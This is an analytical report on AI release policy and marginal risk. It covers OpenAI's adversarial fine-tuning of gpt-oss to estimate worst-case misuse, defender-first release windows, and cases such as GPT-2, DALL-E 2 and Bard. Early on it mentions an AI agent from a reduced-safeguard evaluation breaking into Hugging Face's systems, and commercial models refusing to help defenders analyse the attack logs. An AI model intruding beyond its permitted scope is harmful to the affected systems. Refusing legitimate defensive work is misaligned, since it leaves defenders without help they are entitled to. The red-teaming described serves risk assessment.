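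This matters more for a second release the more the two models differ. Misusers gain nothing by combining copies of the same model. They gain less from having both models if the later one is about as strong as the rival's and refuses about as few requests, although Williams and colleagues note that even slightly different strengths may complement each other. People can also combine models through distillation, as Anthropic's Chinese competitors allegedly did with Claude.

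The claim that a later release adds no misuse is hard to defend, because it requires all three conditions to hold for every group. A later release does sometimes add little misuse. This is most plausible when the earlier model is well known, small enough to run easily and no worse at the dangerous task.

### Whether withholding delays defenders more

Commey's argument that withholding may delay defenders more than attackers rests on his Proposition 1. It compares how long each group has access while the developer holds back, with later years counting for less. Sophisticated adversaries get more access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster. At his baseline rates the difference is small: adversaries get about 73% of the access time that an immediate release would have given them, and defenders get about 67%.

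Commey gives an example of how defenders can fall behind. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was investigating how an AI agent had broken into its systems. The attack came from an OpenAI evaluation that ran a model with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's team asked commercial hosted models to help analyse the records, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events on its own computers, using the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

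This is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders during an emergency. Commey cautions that nobody ran a matched comparison, so the case doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 helped or how often hosted models refuse such requests. It also supports the first open-weight release more than the next one. Hugging Face could already use GLM-5.2, so a second open model of similar ability would have added less for it. Similarly, with the invented rates in the table, the rival's release cuts what a later one adds for defenders from 0.50 to 0.18. A developer that claims its model is harmless because everyone has a substitute therefore can't also claim the full benefit to defenders.

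Defenders sometimes find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find them at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at 0.2, so after a year a release adds 0.82 for the adversaries but only 0.22 for the defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this could happen when the defender was a company like Facebook, which employed many AI researchers and was more likely than its attackers to make a discovery independently. Adversaries can also gain more from a release if the capability is much more useful for attack. In another of Commey's examples, they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain slightly more, because the capability is five times as useful to them.

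Even when defenders gain more access, they may not be able to use it to protect people. Shevlane and Dafoe compare software flaws with weaknesses that are harder to fix. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. But when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master-key systems. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication helps defenders less in AI than in computer security, because AI misuse so often exploits social habits. A model that finds software flaws is therefore close to the best case for release, since defenders can use it to find and fix them.

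To compare whole policies, Commey adds other benefits of access, the harm from opportunists, the friction that safeguards cause for legitimate users, and a one-off penalty for releases that nobody can recall. Proposition 3 covers a simplified version in which harm rises in proportion to capability. As sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster, open release looks better compared with controlled access. The ranking changes at one rate of substitution at most, and it may never change. If opportunists would do enough damage, or if the penalty for irreversible release is large enough, controlled access remains better however quickly sophisticated adversaries get the capability elsewhere. In that case, a rival's release that helps only sophisticated adversaries can't change the ranking.

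Under Proposition 4, the ranking also changes sooner if defenders achieve more by working in large numbers, provided release reaches enough additional defenders. Independent maintainers may understand obscure software or local systems that a few selected companies would overlook.

Commey also considers a state adversary that already has an adequate substitute for the model. Withholding the model doesn't reduce what that state can do, so withholding is worthwhile only if the other misuse and lasting damage it prevents outweigh the protection and other benefits that people lose.

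Commey tested how much the answer depends on his assumptions by comparing four policies at 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with default safeguards were best in 43.6% of them. A defender-first window, in which selected defenders get access before the public, was best in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Skilled users can remove the default safeguards, but in Commey's model the safeguards still deter many casual misusers.

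The amount of opportunistic misuse affected the case for controlled access more than the speed at which sophisticated adversaries found substitutes. Controlled access won in 25.3% of the combinations in the slowest quarter of the range for finding substitutes and 12.9% of those in the fastest quarter. It won in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. A developer that points to what its most capable enemies already have is therefore relying on the less important variable, at least over the ranges Commey chose.

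The result depends heavily on those ranges. Controlled access won in 7.7% of cases when he narrowed them and in 32.3% when he widened them. These percentages aren't probabilities that a policy is right. Nobody has measured how long adversaries or defenders take to find a substitute, how many people misuse a model only when it is easy to get, or how quickly defenders turn access into working protection. The published lags between open and closed models can't replace those measurements, because a comparable model may exist for months before a particular group can use it. His model also treats access as all or nothing, so it can't represent a rival's AI model that is adequate for half of a task.

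### How long a head start lasts

A defender-first window is an attempt to equip defenders without equipping attackers at the same time. For it to give defenders an exclusive head start, they must put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, Proposition 5 gives the probability that they manage this:

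μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)·τ))

Here λ is the adversaries' rate. The first part is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the second is the chance that one side finishes before the window closes. Faster deployment and longer windows help the defenders, and faster substitution by adversaries hurts them.

In Commey's baseline, defenders take just under five months on average to deploy protection (μ = 2.5). A one-year window then succeeds about 70% of the time and a three-month window about 42%. If a rival's release adds 2 to the adversaries' rate, as in the invented example, these chances fall to 46% and 34%. Extending the window beyond a year would barely help, because even an endless one would succeed only 46% of the time. In a bleaker example from Commey, with slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time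 and an endless one hardly more often.

Commey shows that the best length for a window shrinks towards zero as adversaries get faster, if the head start is the window's only benefit and waiting has a downside. But he applies the formula only to sophisticated adversaries. At the invented rate of 0.2 for opportunists, a defender has about an 86% chance of deploying protection within a year and before a given opportunist finds a substitute. So a window may still protect a hospital from amateurs even when a rival's release has made it nearly useless against a state agency.

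The formula describes one typical defender, so a high probability doesn't show how many organisations received the model. It also leaves out fixes that don't work and recipients who leak what they receive. In Commey's baseline, the best window lasts 1.72 years and does only slightly better than releasing the weights immediately with safeguards. He warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. He would tie the public release to what defenders have achieved, such as tested patches, coverage of widely used open-source software, and help for organisations that couldn't have deployed the fixes on their own.

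## Can a developer measure what its own release would add?

Nobody has measured the rates required for Commey's model, so a developer that wants to know what its release would add has to use a substitute it can test, usually how well its AI model does at dangerous tasks compared with the models people already have. OpenAI made a detailed comparison like this in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019.

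### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had tended to estimate harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this only tests the model as released, and a determined attacker can retrain it. So they trained gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost nothing, then made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in cybersecurity, neither of which OpenAI released.

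Their imagined attacker had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. That puts the attacker in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

The team then made two comparisons. The first, which mostly bears on absolute risk, was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High", a capability threshold in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. The second comparison, which bears on marginal risk, was with three open-weight models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's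 Qwen 3 Thinking.

These are the results of OpenAI's own biology tests for the fine-tuned model:

| Test | Expert baseline | Compared with experts | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | 20% | Better | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | Worse | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
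| Finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

Whether a model outperforms experts on the know-how questions depends on the expert baseline. Experts would score 80% if they pooled their answers and took the most common one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also gives a score of 63% for a single expert at the 80th percentile. Every model OpenAI tested beat the single expert, but none beat the pool.

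Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on the know-how questions and lower on the other tests. But in the model card, o3 leads on the know-how questions too. Wallace's team used a near-final version of gpt-oss, so the two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, and a gap of about a point is too small to matter much. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528.

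Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before reaching that number.

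OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions fell short of High in both fields. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what was possible. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### From test scores to harm

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, and in some tests they gave only gpt-oss web browsing. Both choices err in the right direction by making gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so a rival that still matched it was probably at least as capable. But the team may also not have brought out everything gpt-oss could do. They acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the dangerous material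 OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

The evidence that gpt-oss added little is also weaker in cybersecurity and on one biology test. In cybersecurity, o3 was the only comparison, so OpenAI's case depended on gpt-oss being bad at hacking, not on attackers having a substitute. The biology test used unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves and changed enough that no model could have found them online. It may therefore be a better guide to practical troubleshooting than the test with published procedures, and gpt-oss beat all three open models on it even before the malicious fine-tuning. Gpt-oss still scored below the expert baseline, which supports the claim that its absolute ability was limited but not the claim that equally good open models already existed.

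Two models with the same score may also differ in how many people can use them. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. If a rival with the same score needs a rack of these chips, gpt-oss gives the capability to people who couldn't have run the rival. Wallace and colleagues concede that they counted only test scores, not differences such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune.

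Most of the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for steps that would be hard for an attacker. A trial with people comes closer to measuring how much a model actually helps. Zhang describes one from March 2026, in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. That trial compared having AI with not having it. To measure what a second release adds, researchers would have to compare a group that has the existing models with a group that also has the new one. The difference would probably be much smaller, so they would need many more participants to detect it. The result would also depend on who took part, how long they had and which tasks they attempted.

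OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method, and they made 22 recommendations. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. One of the three urgent recommendations it rejected was to measure how well gpt-oss could fill the gaps where closed models refuse, much as the weak models did in Jones and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in questions, so the exercise would reveal little about malicious tasks. That is a fair point about those questions, but nobody measured one of the likelier ways gpt-oss could add harm.

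### Three checks on a rival's model

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss rested largely on the model's own limits. A developer that wants to lower its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones needs to know much more about the rival. According to Williams and colleagues, it must establish that the rival's model has reached the dangerous level of capability, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk. Companies don't explain in their safety frameworks how they would establish any of this.

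When a developer compares its model's capabilities with a rival's, the dangerous mistake is to overestimate the rival's. Developers have difficulty judging even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company that judges a competitor's model from published results has less information, because the competitor may have left out important tests, used different methods or exaggerated.

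When a developer compares its safeguards with a rival's, the dangerous mistake is to underestimate the rival's, because its own release will then seem to add less risk than it does. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and others don't show in a model's answers. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different techniques. Developers can misjudge even their own safeguards. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues expected this to make it worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had seen more of that data, but the two did about equally well.

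A developer can misjudge total risk by assuming that misusers would switch to the rival's model. That assumption depends on the three conditions about awareness, switching and combining models. The developer can also overlook accidents, such as dangerous health advice, which increase with the number of users. Companies haven't defined how large an increase in risk would be "meaningful" or "small".

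All three answers have to be right for the claim to hold. If a developer was 80% sure of each and the chances of error were independent, it would be only 51% sure of the whole claim. A developer that overestimates a rival's capability or underestimates the rival's safeguards can more easily justify lowering its own safeguards, and Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could encourage such misjudgements. A developer that makes the opposite mistakes keeps safeguards it could have dropped, which costs it money but doesn't put anyone in danger.

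Capability and safeguards are much easier to check if the rival's model is downloadable. OpenAI could run the three open models on its own tests, with prompts that got around their refusals. It didn't need to know much about their safeguards, since skilled users can remove most of them. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, but if it works, the model scores lower on the tests. The main obstacle may be legal. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that some major open-weight developers impose legal terms or technical barriers that hinder good-faith testing of their safeguards.

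A developer testing a rival's hosted model will find it hard to separate the model's capability from its safeguards. Anthropic routes certain hacking requests from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a competitor that tested Fable 5 with those requests would be measuring Opus 4.8 instead. If a hosted model refuses a request, the tester doesn't learn what it could have done, and if it answers, the tester doesn't learn whether the rival has flagged the account and would soon have closed it. The rival can also tighten its safeguards the next day, making the comparison out of date.

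Companies have occasionally worked together on evaluations, which could give them better information about each other. An outside body with access to several companies' models is in an even better position to compare them, as AISI was when it compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. Without such help, a developer can support a claim about an open-weight rival far better than one about a hosted rival.

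### Fixed and moving baselines

A developer with perfect information about its rivals would still have to decide what to compare its model with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts a fixed baseline, such as 2023, with a moving one, which includes whatever is available when a model is released. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

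The Forum uses "risk creep" for the gradual rise in total risk that a moving baseline can hide. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice in 2023 had a 20% chance of completing some dangerous task. Five developers release models one after another, and each model raises the chance by 3 percentage points. A fixed rule forbids any release that takes the chance more than 10 points above its 2023 level. A moving rule forbids any release that takes it more than 4 points above what the best existing model allows.

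| Release | Novice's chance of success | Rise since 2023 (limit: 10) | Rise over the best existing model (limit: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 3 | 3 |
| B | 26% | 6 | 3 |
| C | 29% | 9 | 3 |
| D | 32% | 12 | 3 |
| E | 35% | 15 | 3 |

All five models pass the moving rule, though the novice's chance of success has risen from 20% to 35%. The fixed rule stops D. But D can reasonably complain that its restraint prevents only the last three percentage points, because the models from A, B and C are still available. If E doesn't follow the rule, the chance will go up anyway and D will have lost customers to E. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that a fixed baseline could put careful developers at a disadvantage, and that they may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide standards. It adds that a fixed baseline ignores changes in threats that are unrelated to AI.

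The baseline changed while OpenAI was still evaluating gpt-oss. At first, the company mainly compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out. OpenAI added them to its own tests and cited their results as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. OpenAI was right to update the baseline, since those models were available, but gpt-oss itself had become no safer.

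A developer can limit risk creep by using both kinds of baseline. Anthropic's policy at the time of the Forum's report used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model was before safeguards, but let the company reconsider its safeguards if a rival's were weaker. OpenAI asked both whether gpt-oss had reached High and whether it went beyond existing open models. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering both questions, because the second alone wouldn't stop a series of small advances from reaching High.

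The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. That would stop a company from undercutting its rivals, but it wouldn't stop risk creep, because all five developers in the example could have equally strict safeguards and still add three points each. The commitment would also weaken if the industry's standards fell.

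### How often developers make the comparison

Most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which cites the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* but gives no count. The report's 2026 edition presents marginal risk as one way to assess open-weight models and raises the same concern as the Forum about small increases.

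Outsiders often can't tell how carefully a developer has made the comparison. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that developers may currently have little incentive to be open about how they manage the risks of open-weight models. Zhang found that some published safety policies give the education, budget and time of the attackers that developers are worried about, while others give only a label such as "low skilled". Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell which attackers a developer has in mind when it claims that its release adds little risk.

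Not every open-weight developer relies on what is already available. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good, and opened access in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got hosted access, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. This baseline rises as the best closed models improve, so an open model can be much more dangerous than its predecessor while staying just as far behind. The framework therefore also recommends that developers periodically review whether the accumulated increase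 in capability should change the threshold for release. Wallace and colleagues expected in 2025 that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

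## What did AI developers do after a rival released first?

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed explanation of its decision to release gpt-oss. In most earlier cases, outsiders have little more than announcements and dates to help them judge whether a rival's release influenced a company.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and could write coherent paragraphs. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was concerned people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale.

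OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the full model, but hoped its decision would initially limit how many did so and give the field more time for discussion. It promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and sharing the largest with selected partners. MIT Technology Review describes this as a change from OpenAI's earlier position. When OpenAI published the second-smallest version that month, it said that many others could already train a similar model and that this had informed its decision.

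In June Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own copy of the full model and would publish it on 1 July. He asked people to try to talk him out of it. Three OpenAI employees spoke to him for about an hour, but he still planned to publish. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Leahy still stood by most of his original arguments, but he now thought that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers should get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

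Leahy's model turned out to be weaker than he had believed. On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, its error score was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. Leahy wrote in his *Addendum* that his model was probably less dangerous than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. He still withheld it, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because publishing it would undermine his message.

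In August OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 half the size of the full model. It said it planned to release the full model "in a few months", unless its partners' findings or misuse of the new version changed its mind. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size copy.

Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did publish one. They had never worked on language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing that Google provided. *OpenGPT-2* reported results similar to GPT-2's on most tests. It argued that many other people could do what the team had done, and that defenders needed large language models to counter machine-written text. The team had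 tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators for technical details, without success.

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported. The Brown students' release does not appear to have prompted this, because OpenAI had announced its plan before they published. OpenAI's other reasons were that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that people in a survey gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the version that was already public. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its original plan, though that plan dated only from May, so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release.

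By OpenAI's account, the general ease of copying GPT-2 did still influence its decisions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the company's report on the staged release, that secrecy could no longer work because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, so motivated people could reproduce the rest. On this reasoning, OpenAI's own earlier disclosures were a reason for the next one. But nothing OpenAI published shows that the Brown release changed the outcome or the date.

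Other developers also imitated OpenAI's caution. Grover's developers held back their largest versions at first, Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a model about as large as the GPT-2 versions already available. One developer's restraint can therefore spread to others, at least for a few months. Solaiman and colleagues thought developers needed better ways to talk to each other about unpublished work. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI hadn't known whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar.

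Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which argued for releasing a model like GPT-3 on the grounds that others could already build one. EleutherAI claimed that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. It also claimed that if volunteers with donated computers could build one, almost anyone could. This second claim was premature, since EleutherAI's own attempt to replicate GPT-3 fell short. But EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

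In 2024, Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, looked back at the decision and warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage.

### Image generators

OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022, and at first let only selected people use it. The company feared that people would use it to spread disinformation, according to Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022). Officials also worried that too many users would overload its servers, a reason for a waiting list that has little to do with safety.

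Google was even more cautious with its image generators, Imagen and Parti. It refused to release the models, their code or even a public demonstration because of concerns about bias, harassment and misinformation. These details come from *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2024), a repost of a Washington Post article from September 2022.

In July a start-up called Midjourney opened its image generator to the public with fewer restrictions than OpenAI's. Another start-up, Stability AI, followed in late August with Stable Diffusion, which was free. Stability AI first hosted the model before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Emad Mostaque, who led the project, called restrictions like OpenAI's "paternalistic".

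About five weeks later OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone. Its announcements show how access grew during 2022:

| Date | Who could use DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|
| April | A limited number of trusted users |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week |
| 20 July | Up to 1 million people from the waiting list, over several weeks |
| 28 September | Anyone who signed up |
| 3 November | Developers too, who could build it into their own products |

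OpenAI said it removed DALL·E's waitlist because it had learned from how people used the model. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company said it had made its filters more robust and developed new ways to detect and stop misuse, but it didn't mention its rivals.

The dates partly support this account. At the rate set in OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), admitting a million people would have taken about 19 years. OpenAI abandoned that rate in July, a month before Stable Diffusion came out. The Decoder also reported that a central goal of the closed test was to prepare a product that anyone could use. OpenAI would probably have opened DALL-E 2 eventually without pressure from Stable Diffusion.

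But rivals may well have led OpenAI to open DALL-E 2 to everyone sooner. Midjourney launched publicly in the same month that OpenAI invited a million people, when it was still unclear whether OpenAI would ever open DALL-E 2 to everyone. With GPT-2, by contrast, OpenAI had announced its plan before the Brown students published. By early October, Romero (2022), in *What You May Have Missed #3*, thought that most of his readers either already had access to DALL-E or were using Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, and that DALL-E was less attractive than it had been in April. Five weeks is also a short time to react. The case for influence is therefore stronger than for GPT-2, but it still rests on timing.

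OpenAI relaxed its rules on content as well. It had asked about 25 outside researchers to look for dangers, and they recommended blocking users from generating or uploading realistic faces. OpenAI let people generate them anyway but told testers not to share them on social media. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said that removing the feature would have kept the company from learning how to offer it safely. In June, before either start-up had launched publicly, OpenAI lifted the ban on sharing. In September, after both had launched, it allowed users to upload and edit pictures with realistic faces, and again gave better safeguards as its reason. The Post's reporter was still able to edit pictures of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, although OpenAI's rules forbade images of public figures.

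By then, Stable Diffusion's users had shown some of the harm an image generator with fewer restrictions could do, making pictures of the climate activist Greta Thunberg in a bikini and "shot in the head". Stability AI responded by releasing technology to block unsafe images. OpenAI never followed Stability AI in publishing weights. After Stable Diffusion made a comparable capability downloadable, OpenAI widened access to a model it could still monitor and filter, though this may not have been a response to Stable Diffusion.

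Google waited much longer. It gave some business customers access to Imagen in 2023 but didn't add Imagen to its public chatbot until February 2024, about 17 months after Stable Diffusion's release.

### Chatbots

Google announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021. Google warned that such models could repeat biases, hateful language and misleading information from their training data, and it didn't offer LaMDA to the public. The model became famous in June 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that it was sentient. In August, Google started letting small groups of Americans try it in a few restricted demonstrations.

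Google kept its restrictions even though people could talk to comparable chatbots elsewhere. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to Americans that month. In September, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had helped create LaMDA and then left Google, opened their own chatbot service, Character.AI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free hosted service, and it gained a million users within five days. CNBC reported that Google employees asked at a company meeting in December whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, replied that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because of the risk to its reputation. Later that month the New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red" because people might ask a chatbot instead of using Google Search.

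On 20 January 2023 the Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products and to speed up the reviews that checked whether new products were fair and ethical. On 6 February Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and gave it to selected testers. On 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, Google opened a waiting list for the public in the United States and Britain. It removed the waiting list in May.

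Google said publicly that outside testing would help Bard meet a high standard of quality and safety. In April Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on responsible AI, had overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with safeguards and disclaimers.

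This is the best evidence in any of the four cases that a rival's release changed a company's restraint. The reported presentation showed Google reconsidering how much risk to accept soon after ChatGPT's success, so the evidence doesn't depend only on the dates. But it is second-hand, and Google had already begun testing LaMDA with outsiders, so it might have released a chatbot later anyway. ChatGPT probably had more effect on when Google released one, and on how much internal doubt it was willing to override, than on whether it would ever release one.

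BlenderBot and Character.AI were both public before ChatGPT, but Google released Bard only after ChatGPT, which threatened Google's search business in a way the earlier two had not. It is therefore hard to argue that Google was only waiting for another developer to go first.

### Face search

A face-search tool takes a photograph of a stranger and finds other pictures of them, which often reveal their name. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in 2011 that Google had built such technology but withheld it because people could use it in very bad ways. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop.

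Facebook had the technology too. In 2023 Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported that its engineers had made a prototype by early 2017. One of them wore a cap with a smartphone strapped to the brim, and the phone spoke the name of the person he was looking at. Facebook never released it. The company did use face recognition to suggest people for users to tag in photos, but that feature didn't let users search for strangers.

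Two Polish programmers started PimEyes, a face-search website, in 2017. In January 2020 Hill revealed that another small company, Clearview AI, had collected about 3 billion pictures from Facebook, YouTube and other websites. Clearview said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its tool in the previous year. Clearview sold mainly to police, while anyone could use PimEyes to look up a person they had seen on the street.

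Google and Facebook demanded that Clearview stop collecting pictures from their sites, and neither responded by releasing its own version. In November 2021 Facebook shut down its face-recognition system, saying it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and the lack of clear rules. It had also agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law that lets people sue companies for collecting scans of their faces without consent.

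A company that followed a rival's release also risked restrictions and fines like Clearview's. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States. European regulators fined it repeatedly, including a €30.5 million fine in the Netherlands in 2024.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since reconsidered. In February 2026 the Times reported that Meta planned to add a feature called Name Tag to its smart glasses, possibly that year, to identify people for the wearer. Meta was considering whether to limit it to people the wearer was connected to on its services or also include strangers with public accounts. Either version would be narrower than PimEyes, which searches the open web. Meta reportedly wrote in an internal document that the political climate made it a good time to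 launch, because groups likely to object would be busy with other concerns.

In the six years after Hill revealed Clearview's work, neither Google nor Meta offered the public a general tool for identifying strangers, though anyone could use one elsewhere. If Meta does release Name Tag, the reported document suggests this will be more because it expects less opposition than because of what PimEyes had made possible nine years earlier.

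### Why some companies followed and others didn't

In every case, someone had already made a comparable capability available outside the company that was holding back. That alone can't explain why some companies followed quickly, others slowly and others not at all. What they stood to lose varied a great deal more:

| Capability | Cost of continuing to hold back | Main risk of following | Did the company follow? |
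|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Low, as OpenAI sold no product based on it | Misuse, of which OpenAI had seen little evidence | Yes, as already planned |
| DALL-E 2 | Losing users to two start-ups | Fake or abusive pictures | Yes, about five weeks after Stable Diffusion |
| Imagen | Low at first, as Google's main business didn't depend on it | Biased or abusive pictures under Google's name | Only gradually, from 2023 |
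| LaMDA | Losing users of its search engine | False or offensive answers under Google's name | Yes, in under four months |
| Face search | Low, as neither company sold such a tool | Lawsuits and public anger | Not with a general tool |

These comparisons can't prove much. The cases are well known partly because a company announced its restraint and a rival then ignored it. A developer that quietly kept something back, and continued to do so after a rival's release, would be much harder to find. The cases also aren't independent, since Google and OpenAI each appear in three. With so few cases and several possible explanations, almost any theory could fit. The costs in the table were also judged in hindsight, and apart from Google's reported presentation there is little direct evidence of how executives weighed them.

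Google's three decisions are the most useful comparison because they involve the same company. Google moved quickly when ChatGPT threatened its search business, slowly when start-ups offered image generators, and not at all when small companies offered face search. Competition may explain these differences, though the technology and its dangers also varied. Google's behaviour before and after ChatGPT supports that explanation, because the product and its dangers hadn't changed much between September and January.

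Concern for reputation can lead a developer to delay a release or to hurry one. In December 2022, Dean gave reputation as a reason for caution, since people expected more accurate answers from Google than from a start-up. Once ChatGPT was popular, Google also risked appearing to have fallen behind. Google faced no such pressure over face search, since few people would have thought less of it for failing to match Clearview.

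The legal risk was also much more specific for face search than for image generation. A company that collected face scans knew which law its opponents would use and roughly how much a settlement could cost. In 2022, far fewer such laws applied to developers of image generators. Maarten Sap, one of the outside researchers who tested DALL-E 2, complained of "a severe lack of legislation" limiting harmful uses.

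Evidence of harm seems to have mattered less consistently. OpenAI cited a lack of such evidence when it released the full GPT-2, but it opened access to DALL-E 2 after people had started abusing Stable Diffusion. It could argue that its own filters would prevent much of that abuse. Google and Facebook could less easily argue this about face search, because identifying a stranger is both the purpose of the tool and the main harm.

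## What do developers' safety rules allow after a rival's release?

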